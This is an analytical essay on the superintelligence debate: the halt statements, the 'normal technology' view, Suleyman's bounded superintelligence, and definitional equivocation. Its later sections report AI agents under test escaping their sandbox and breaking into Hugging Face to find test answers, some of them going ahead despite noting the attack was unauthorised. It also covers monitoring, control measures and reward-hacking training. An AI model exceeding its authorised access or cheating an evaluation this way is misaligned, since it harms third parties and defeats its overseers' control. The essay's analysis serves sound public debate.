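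The word "doomer" covers both views, although they can lead to different policies. Suppose new safety rules would halve the risk from superintelligence. Someone who put the risk at 90 per cent would now put it at 45 and still want to stop development, while someone who started at 10 per cent would be left with 5 and might accept that in return for cures for disease. Progress in safety research could also change the second person's position, but the first expects research with present methods to fail. Either could favour a halt now without being certain of disaster.

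### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The forerunner of today's campaign was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published in May 2023. It called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not mention superintelligence or propose that anyone stop building anything.

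The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, went much further in October 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* demands "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that nobody lifts until two conditions hold:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably",
- "strong public buy-in".

In the preamble, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the institute's press release, Hardin says it need only outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The system with 98 wins, which beat the best specialist on 70 tasks out of 100, would count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the preamble. The statement also leaves open who would enforce the prohibition, who would judge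 the scientific consensus and how much public support is "strong".

The signatories range from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They also include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am. More than 15,000 people had signed by 22 October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter, and the count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The press release lists no head of a leading AI company, probably because signing this statement, unlike the one from 2023, would mean agreeing to give up something they are trying to build.

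Members of such a broad group can agree on a sentence but interpret it differently. In the press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, while Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. He thus includes harm in the definition, which the preamble does not. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, thinks the companies' meaning of the word includes flooding people with low-quality content and making money from advertisements.

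### Extinction, jobs or control

Advocates of a halt differ in which danger they mention first. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* named only extinction, and its preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Yudkowsky and Soares put everyone's death in their title. The 2025 preamble begins with "human economic obsolescence", then lists the loss of freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security, and finally extinction.

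There is a case for emphasizing extinction, job loss or loss of control. Extinction would most clearly justify a worldwide halt, but MIRI's researchers acknowledge that it sounds fantastical to many people. Job loss is easier to imagine, though a government could respond to it with taxes and retraining and let the companies carry on. Concern about control appeals to people who disagree about the other dangers. Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security official who signed the statement, objects to casting the discussion as "doomers" against optimists and asks developers to show that their technology "cannot escape human control". Sanders and Casar also stress control when they promote their bill. MIRI's researchers are blunt about extinction, but they hope that an "off switch" for advanced AI projects will win wider support because it would help with smaller accidents too.

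Advocates can lose credibility by telling vivid stories about control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory, has told television audiences that GPT-4 got past a visual puzzle by hiring a human worker and pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine found that researchers had told the model to hire someone and given it an account and a false name. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight, but the story is poor evidence that the model would have come up with the plan on its own.

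The danger a prohibition is meant to prevent also affects when the prohibition should end. If developers learned to build a superintelligence that always obeyed its operators, that would address the worry about losing control and might satisfy the statement's first condition. But such a superintelligence could still put most people out of work, and voters who supported the prohibition to prevent that could withhold the "public buy-in" that the second condition requires.

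## The pragmatic case and the critics of the term

Pragmatists want policy to deal with actual systems, uses and institutions, but for different reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society absorbs every new technology slowly, however capable it is. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to build superintelligence, but only with built-in limits. Critics of the term, such as James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, think that talk of superintelligence gives attention and authority to the companies that build AI.

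### Why a better model may change little at first

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations gradually start using those products. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up diffusion much, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

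Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing steam with electric power. The gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rebuilt their factories around the production line and reorganised work. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that many writers on AGI treat it as an alchemist's solvent that will simply dissolve human institutions.

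In a more recent example, the software company Epic had a program for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect mistakes like this to keep adoption slow wherever errors are dangerous.

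They also cite a study of American adults from August 2024, which found that 40 per cent used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. These figures are too old to be much of a guide to 2026.

The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because an AI agent, unlike a motor, might help to redesign the workplace around it. It might write the software that connects it to a firm's records and then teach the staff to use it. Narayanan distrusts the idea of AI as a "drop-in replacement" for workers because factory owners tried to use electricity that way and failed. But firms routinely put new people into existing jobs, so the more an AI agent resembles a new employee, the less well the precedent holds.

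### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They doubt that anyone can rank different species, let alone machines, on a single scale of intelligence, and they think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the important comparison is between AI and people using AI.

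Genewein and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. That makes the comparison coherent, but anyone who faces a superintelligence will have newer technology. The disagreement is then about whether people with AI tools will keep up with AI working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people don't keep up in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than let the machine choose the moves, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess.

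They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. The second is that it will not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that was very good at raising money for charity would not clearly refute the second prediction, since people often give willingly.

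In their account of loss of control, a system first gains power as it becomes more capable and then uses that power badly. They think catastrophists give up on preventing the first step and rely on giving the system the right goals. They would rather limit its power, for instance by giving it access only to what a task requires, monitoring it and having it stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan telling an interviewer that power depends partly on the environment in which people deploy a system, "and that environment is something that we control".

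People can also give that control away, because an agent with more access is more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think markets and regulation will usually punish carelessness, citing self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. This is encouraging, but a car crash is easy to see and to blame on somebody, whereas a firm might not notice for months that its agent had copied customer data. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies have strong reasons to give machines power.

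### An attacker does not wait for diffusion

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of risk. He argued that AI produces dangers that even its developers don't anticipate, and that governments may need to take "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*.

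Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse. A hospital has to test a new model and train its staff before using it, but an attacker can use the same model on the day it comes out. To address misuse, the two therefore argue for resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society so that attacks do less harm. Good backups, for example, protect a hospital whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments for neglecting this work, and warn that continued neglect may force officials into harsher and less effective measures.

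They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

By this standard, the ban Sanders and Casar propose is only partly extraordinary. It is precautionary, but it would have to pass Congress like any other bill. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the kind of danger. If a criminal misuses a model, the criminal is mainly to blame, and a ban punishes the toolmaker. But Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is much weaker if a system escapes its developer's control, because the developer is then responsible.

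They also doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI in a few hands, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques of AI are public, and they think rival states can match the leading models within months. A catastrophist could answer that training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are also hard to get. Restricting chips would help a government trying to stop the next model from being trained, but it wouldn't keep existing models from spreading.

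### Suleyman's superintelligence with limits

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, gives a fairly standard definition of superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. He proposes instead to build "humanist superintelligence", which would tend to be specific to one field, have limited autonomy and always serve people.

His fear of unlimited superintelligence is close to the catastrophists'. He argues that if a system keeps improving itself, people will have to keep it under control forever, and every company and government will have to manage it. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring explanation of how they would do that.

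Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is his main evidence that a narrower system would be worth having. It solved 85 per cent of the difficult published cases in Microsoft's test, while human doctors solved at most about 20 per cent. But Epic's program also did well before hospitals used it, so the result is little evidence of how MAI-DxO would perform on the wards. The result also can't show that limits on a much more capable system would hold.

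One of Suleyman's examples hardly fits the description. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act, work and feel supported, and that adapts to "the contours of our life". Such a companion would cover about as many fields as a human friend does. Its safety would have to come from limits on its autonomy, which he doesn't specify.

Suleyman has also described humanist superintelligence as AI "designed to remain controllable". A system designed this way can still prove uncontrollable, so customers can learn from the name what Microsoft intends, but not whether it has succeeded.

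Microsoft had commercial reasons to want a superintelligence of its own. Its earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the new team as an attempt to catch up in an expensive race. However, Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability, which could put it at a disadvantage if rivals don't do the same.

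Suleyman admits that less safe systems might develop faster. He calls for coordination between companies and governments and welcomes oversight, but doesn't propose a particular law. His plan also needs narrow systems to deliver most of the benefits, but Amodei's forecast for biology implies that they won't.

### What the critics of the term object to

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan describes the superintelligence of public debate as a mind that surpasses people in all domains, can improve itself and may be hostile. Most scholars leave self-improvement and hostility out of the definition. O'Sullivan is describing a story he thinks companies tell, in which only the people building this dangerous mind can protect everyone else from it.

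Much of O'Sullivan's evidence concerns harm that is already happening. Software sets the pace of Amazon's warehouse workers and monitors their breaks. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it out. He argues that these workers are left out of the discussion when officials and journalists concentrate on extinction.

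In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) gives a more specific example, Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress. Altman proposed licences for future systems but said they were "not for what these models are capable of today". According to O'Shaughnessy, Altman brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, which affected products OpenAI was already selling. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated that year likewise applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

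O'Sullivan wants workers to help decide how employers use algorithms, and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over facial recognition. He also suggests that developers should have to show their systems are safe before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many catastrophists would readily support the last two proposals, but Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object because both are precautionary.

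### Useful to companies, and still possibly true

The critics claim that talk of superintelligence serves the companies and that it is false. There is decent evidence for the first claim. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI that improves* (2026) reports that investors valued Recursive Superintelligence at $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 employees and no released product. They may have been paying for the founders, who had held senior positions at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as much as for the idea in the name. Altman's testimony is clearer evidence, because he answered questions about his products by talking about systems that did not exist.

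Talk of superintelligence has also caused trouble for the companies. Sanders and Casar have proposed dissolving companies that build it, which they could hardly have done if nobody had taken the idea seriously.

O'Sullivan goes further and calls the shift of attention "neither accidental nor benign". His own history makes this harder to believe as an account of the idea's origin, because he traces the idea from Good in the 1960s through Yudkowsky to Bostrom, none of whom was selling AI. Executives may well have found the idea useful later and spread it with far more money than its inventors had.

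His legal examples are mixed. The 2023 American executive order on AI addressed civil rights, competition and labour, though he notes that its strongest duties fell on the largest models. He accepts that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about those harms.

Even if the first claim is correct, the second does not follow. A company that sells flood insurance gains when people expect floods, which is a reason to give its forecast less weight, but whether the river rises depends on the rain. If the company would predict a flood just as readily in a dry year as in a wet one, a customer learns nothing about the river from its prediction. She should return to her earlier belief and check the rainfall figures, rather than conclude that the river will stay low.

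The same caution applies to reassuring claims. A company that wants to avoid licences and bans has good reason to call its product a normal technology, but that motive doesn't make Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

### The forecast underneath

In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) called people "normalizers" if they argue about AI as they once argued about social media or cryptocurrency. Some worry about bias and monopoly, and others are excited about start-ups. He thought most people who dismiss warnings of doom are really "superintelligence skeptics". If so, their seeming argument about priorities depends on a forecast they haven't defended.

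This reply works well against O'Sullivan. He writes that his proposals don't depend on whether AGI arrives, and many of them would be worth adopting either way. But he also treats time spent on aligning future systems as time taken from people suffering now. That is a good reason to spend less time on alignment if superintelligence is a century away, but not if it is five years away. He points out that since the middle of the last century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. Their record is a reason to distrust any confident prediction of when it will arrive, including predictions that it is far off.

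O'Shaughnessy wrote in 2023 that nothing guaranteed AI would keep improving with more data and computing power, and that new breakthroughs would be needed to keep up the pace. Models have improved enormously since then, whether or not that took the breakthroughs he had in mind. His warning about diverted attention is still reasonable, but he can no longer support it by pointing to the weaknesses of the models of 2023.

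The reply misses Suleyman, who expects medical superintelligence within a few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor openly say that "AI is normal technology" is partly a prediction. They reject a "fast takeoff" and describe what they consider the "median outcome". But a median outcome is a poor guide to preparing for disaster, which is why homeowners buy fire insurance even though a house doesn't burn down in the median year.

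Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that drastic restrictions cost far more than an insurance premium. They also argued in a 2024 essay, which they list in *At a glance*, that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. But without a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe, nobody can show that it is low enough to ignore.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. She objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because effects can arrive gradually at first and still end up unlike anything before them. Part of this dispute is about the word. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over even most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook.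 Few people would call that normal.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have made of 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. Two months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was already the main reason for the recent speed of AI progress.

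Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He notes that the term can cover anything from a program that tries out small changes to a model, which researchers have had for years, to a system that replaces all the world's AI researchers. He expects near-term self-improvement to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models faster. Creativity is much harder to check, and he thinks language models seem nowhere close to producing great human inventions. OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which came after the talk, is some evidence against that view, although people can also check a proof.

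He adds that self-improvement would not automatically lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles, such as the length of clinical trials, lie outside the computer lab. This is a good argument about cures but a weaker one about weapons, since an attacker doesn't have to run a clinical trial.

The figures from AI companies are harder to interpret than they look. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but acknowledges that AI cannot yet design its own successor. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI made that part instantaneous and changed nothing else, a project would go only 1.5 times as fast. So either AI is also speeding up planning and testing, which would count against Narayanan's argument, or much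 of the extra code isn't extra progress, and a count of code can't distinguish between the two.

His team has also measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, and would then complete ten in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose dramatically across about two years of models from three leading companies, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

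In May, Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In August they reported that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but that finding rests on only two case studies.

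The attack on Hugging Face, days after the talk in Seoul, is harder to fit into their framework. They hold that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that OpenAI's agents broke in while still in a cyber evaluation. A column in ITWeb argues that incidents in which agents "go rogue" should be treated as failures of permissions and supervision, since people gave the agents their access. That is right about who is responsible, but the agents' access explains only how they were able to break in, not why they did.

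Narayanan and Kapoor recommended limited access and constant monitoring in 2025. OpenAI may have applied these controls badly, in which case the attack is only weak evidence against their approach. But such controls may also be very hard to apply to agents this capable. If the controls themselves are inadequate, Narayanan and Kapoor will need another way to keep power from a capable system.

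## How a definition can settle the conclusion in advance

On the day he announced his bill, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", Axios reported. Anyone who accepts this description grants, before hearing any evidence about how AI systems behave, that people might lose control of a superintelligence. An optimist can assume the opposite conclusion by defining superintelligence as a helpful assistant.

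### Dangerous or harmless by definition

If "superintelligence" means AI that people cannot control, then "superintelligence is dangerous" is true by definition, just as "poison is harmful" is true because "poison" means a harmful substance. Nobody learns from these sentences whether a particular mushroom is poisonous or a particular AI system is dangerous. Somebody has to test the mushroom or the system to find out. If a company built a machine that outperformed every expert at every task and always switched off when asked, the machine would not refute the claim that superintelligence is dangerous, because by this definition it would not be a superintelligence.

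A definition can also include safety. Suleyman says "humanist superintelligence" would always serve people, so a system that turned on its users would not count as one, even if Microsoft had advertised it as one. "Humanist superintelligence is safe" is then true by definition, just as "superintelligence is dangerous" is when the definition includes danger, and neither claim helps predict how a real system would behave. The same is true of Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" if the term covers only assistants that are loyal to their users.

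These definitions reword the factual question without answering it. Instead of asking whether superintelligence is dangerous, people have to ask whether anyone could build a superintelligence, or whether a particular system is one, and they need much the same evidence to answer.

A harm condition can still be useful in a law. A ban on dangerous dogs spares harmless ones, and officials can often recognise a dangerous dog because it has bitten someone. But the first harm from a superintelligence might be the catastrophe legislators wanted to prevent, so they would need a way to identify the system beforehand.

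It also matters whether a definition describes what a system could do or what it would do. Sanders and Casar want to ban systems with the capacity to overthrow governments. This definition implies that a superintelligence could overthrow a government, but not that it would try. Most armies have the same capacity, and few use it. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares's definition implies that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity, but not that it would start one.

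### A word that changes sense halfway

An argument can have two true premises and still fail because a word means different things in each. Philosophers call this equivocation. Here is an invented example:

1. Superintelligence is AI that people cannot control.
2. Several companies are building superintelligence.
3. Therefore, several companies are building AI that people cannot control.

The first premise is true if "superintelligence" means something like what Sanders meant by it. The second is true if the word covers whatever companies sell under that name, including Meta's personal assistant. But the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both premises. If it has Sanders's meaning in both, the second premise already includes what the argument was supposed to prove. If it has Meta's meaning in both, the first premise becomes the claim that people cannot control a personal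 assistant, which needs a good deal of evidence.

Optimists can make the same mistake. If they define superintelligence as something that helps people with everyday tasks, then Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, seems to want to ban that help.

Adding a premise can repair the numbered argument, for example that people could not control any AI that outperformed them at most tasks. This is a substantial claim about the world, and catastrophists do argue for it, but the equivocation makes supporting it seem unnecessary.

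The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), find a subtler equivocation in the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has.

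The usual example is an AI that has the goal of making paperclips and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why Müller and Cannon think a superintelligence would not do this. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest. They reason that ethics is surely one of those domains, so a superintelligence would realise that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong and would choose a better goal.

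Müller and Cannon thus draw reassurance from a definition, much as Sanders draws alarm from one. But the definition is too weak to support their conclusion, because "virtually all" allows exceptions, and a system could be hopeless at ethics and still qualify as superintelligent.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician, argues without that loophole. He accepts that the AI could think about ethics, and asks what standard it would use to compare its present goal with a new one, such as protecting ecosystems. While it is deciding, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips. Usually that means keeping the goal it has. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one takes up ecosystem protection, and promises it a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then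 change its goal, but only for the sake of the paperclips.

Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, so "intelligence" can mean the same thing in each. He leaves some questions open in case there are moral truths that don't depend on anybody's goals. His reply to the charge of equivocation is convincing, but it assumes the AI has a single clear goal by which it judges everything else. He doubts that people have such a goal, and engineers don't write one into today's AI systems either.

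*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a different switch in the same argument. Bostrom gave reasons to think that a highly intelligent machine could in theory have almost any motivation. According to the post, people defend this modest claim but then rely on a stronger one when they judge how likely hostile AI is. To show that hostile AI is probable and not just possible, catastrophists need their separate claims about how training shapes an AI's goals.

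### One risk and three percentages

A change of definition can also change a probability estimate, even if nobody's beliefs change. In this invented example, a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that human-level AI will exist by 2045, which includes a 20 per cent chance that vastly superhuman AI will exist by then. If vastly superhuman AI exists, she puts the chance that it causes a catastrophe at 40 per cent. Otherwise she expects no catastrophe from AI.

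Of 100 possible futures, 80 have human-level AI, and 20 of those also have vastly superhuman AI. A catastrophe happens in 40 per cent of those 20, or 8 futures, so her estimate of the total risk is 8 per cent. A journalist asks her how likely a catastrophe is "given superintelligence".

| What the forecaster means by "superintelligence" | Chance that it exists | Risk if it exists | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
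| AI at human level or above | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| AI vastly better than humans | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| AI that causes a catastrophe | 8% | 100% | 8% |

She could truthfully answer 10, 40 or 100 per cent. The 8 catastrophic futures are the same in every row, and the definition only changes how many harmless ones she counts alongside them. If she thought human-level AI was also risky, the number of catastrophic futures would be higher, but it would still be the same in every row.

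If one forecaster uses a broad definition of superintelligence and puts the danger at 10 per cent, a second who says 40 might still agree with her completely, because he might be using a different definition. Or he might use her definition and think the danger is four times as great. Readers can't tell which unless they also know what he means by superintelligence and how likely he thinks such a system is.

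The choice of definition matters much more if it becomes the basis for a ban. Under the strict definition, a perfectly effective ban on superintelligence would prevent the 8 catastrophes but also rule out 12 futures in which vastly superhuman AI does no harm. Under the broad definition, it would prevent the same 8 catastrophes but rule out 72 harmless futures, including 60 in which AI never gets far beyond human level. The forecaster could sensibly support the first ban and oppose the second. Under the third definition, a ban would rule out no harmless futures, but regulators would have to know in advance which systems would cause a catastrophe.

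### One break-in, three readings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI noticed eight days later. Commentators have variously described the event as a loss of control, a security failure and an engineering problem that competent people could fix.

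Yoshua Bengio called the data breach involving an OpenAI-linked AI agent a "real-world case that should serve as a wake-up call", according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. He thinks AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive to reach goals nobody intended, and wants urgent action to prevent such cases. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider the breach the first loss of control outside the laboratory. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited it as a case of AI "escaping human control" to support the ban on superintelligence and the pause.

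The company accepted much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the break-in a "warning shot" that showed loss-of-control incidents were possible. The company's remedies were much milder than a ban. It temporarily paused some training, isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It is also training models to stop when a task proves impossible.

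Others saw mainly a failure of security. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the incident "a major security failure that the company has turned into a PR opportunity". He compares AI agents to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want, and he expects this to keep happening because people can never specify a goal completely. He thinks pauses and kill switches are futile because freely available models are only months behind the leading ones, and he wants defenders to have the best AI instead. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the leading American models refused to help, so the company had to use a Chinese one.

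Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the BBC that other companies should strengthen their defences, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that digital test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their most sensitive systems from the internet.

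Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called such incidents "totally preventable" and the test environments "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). This implies that better design and supervision would be enough, without a pause. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also considered the attack preventable and said OpenAI's management was responsible for it.

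### Does the label decide the remedy?

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, replied to Bengio that the two ways of framing the event call for different remedies. She thinks that people who say the model "wants" or "chooses" something will turn to technical research on alignment and treat such incidents as inevitable, while people who focus on the company that built and tested the model will ask for compulsory testing, incident reports and liability for foreseeable harm. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, made a similar complaint in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). He pointed out that people decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of a rogue AI deflects some of the criticism from the company.

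Dignum's pattern fits OpenAI fairly well, since it described what its agents did and then promised more alignment research. It doesn't fit Sanders, who talks about AI escaping control and wants to send people to prison, or Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus stressed that the system was following instructions and had set itself no high-level goal, yet he suggested slowing down or pausing AI development. Schneier and LeCun both blame poor security, but Schneier thinks there are no good answers and LeCun thinks the answer is easy. The remedy people choose seems to depend at least as much on what they expect from the next models as on what they call the event.

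The readings are also partly compatible, since poor isolation explains how the agents got out and their training may explain why they tried. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded complicated cheating, which may have made these agents more inclined to cheat. This counts against LeCun's claim that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". They had been told to hack, but had not been asked to attack Hugging Face. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead, while others refused to take part.

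LeCun can point to other findings by OpenAI. The instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when many agents are running. If half of them would otherwise attack, the reduction would still leave one in 200 attacking, or about six in a group of 1,200. Even one might be too many if it could pass its method on to the rest. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes its models find but cannot patch everything a creative AI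 might do.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people read it. Investigators from two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, saw limited records for six days, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the computer scientist John Thickstun argued that OpenAI stresses the danger of its technology to advertise its power. He said this in July, before OpenAI reported costly delays to its research. Those delays make publicity a less likely explanation for OpenAI's response, though not for how it described the incident.

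### An incident that did not count

The phrase "loss of control" has the same problem as "superintelligence". *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)* reviewed existing definitions and found no agreed one that policymakers could use. It proposes three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** can cause great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain.
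- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as it could be, such as human extinction.

The break-in was probably a deviation, since the damage was limited and OpenAI stopped the agents once it found them. Someone could argue for the middle category because OpenAI took so long to find them. The break-in was clearly not strict loss of control. Bengio and LeCun could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI "lost control" while agreeing about everything that happened.

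California's frontier AI law counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the attack there did not meet that condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, so the company had no duty to report the attack to the state. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* adds that the frontier AI laws in Illinois and New York would not have required a report either.

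An official who counted only critical safety incidents would have found none here. If a company cited that count as evidence that its models stay under control, its evidence would depend on how the term was defined. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because officials who receive a report of every minor fault may miss the serious ones. But this definition also excludes near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt.

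### Replacing the word with a description

Describing a system instead of calling it "superintelligence" can show whether two people really disagree. It can also keep a definition from settling the conclusion in advance. "Superintelligence is dangerous" might become "an AI that outperforms the best specialists at most tasks would resist being switched off". That claim could be false, and people can look for evidence against it. The forecaster could tell the journalist that she sees a 20 per cent chance of vastly superhuman AI and a 40 per cent chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. It would then be clear that the 40 per cent doesn't refer to human-level AI.

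The description has to use words that people understand in the same way, which isn't always easy. Applying the phrase "AI that people cannot control" requires a judgment about whether an eight-day delay in stopping the system counts as a lack of control, even though the phrase sounds descriptive. It helps to specify, for instance, how quickly operators must be able to stop the system and what it may do in the meantime.

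Bengio, Schneier and LeCun could probably all accept that OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company, and that OpenAI took eight days to notice. They would still disagree about whether a well-built environment could hold a much more capable model. OpenAI can test whether today's agents escape a better environment, but if they don't, that is only weak evidence that it would hold their successors.

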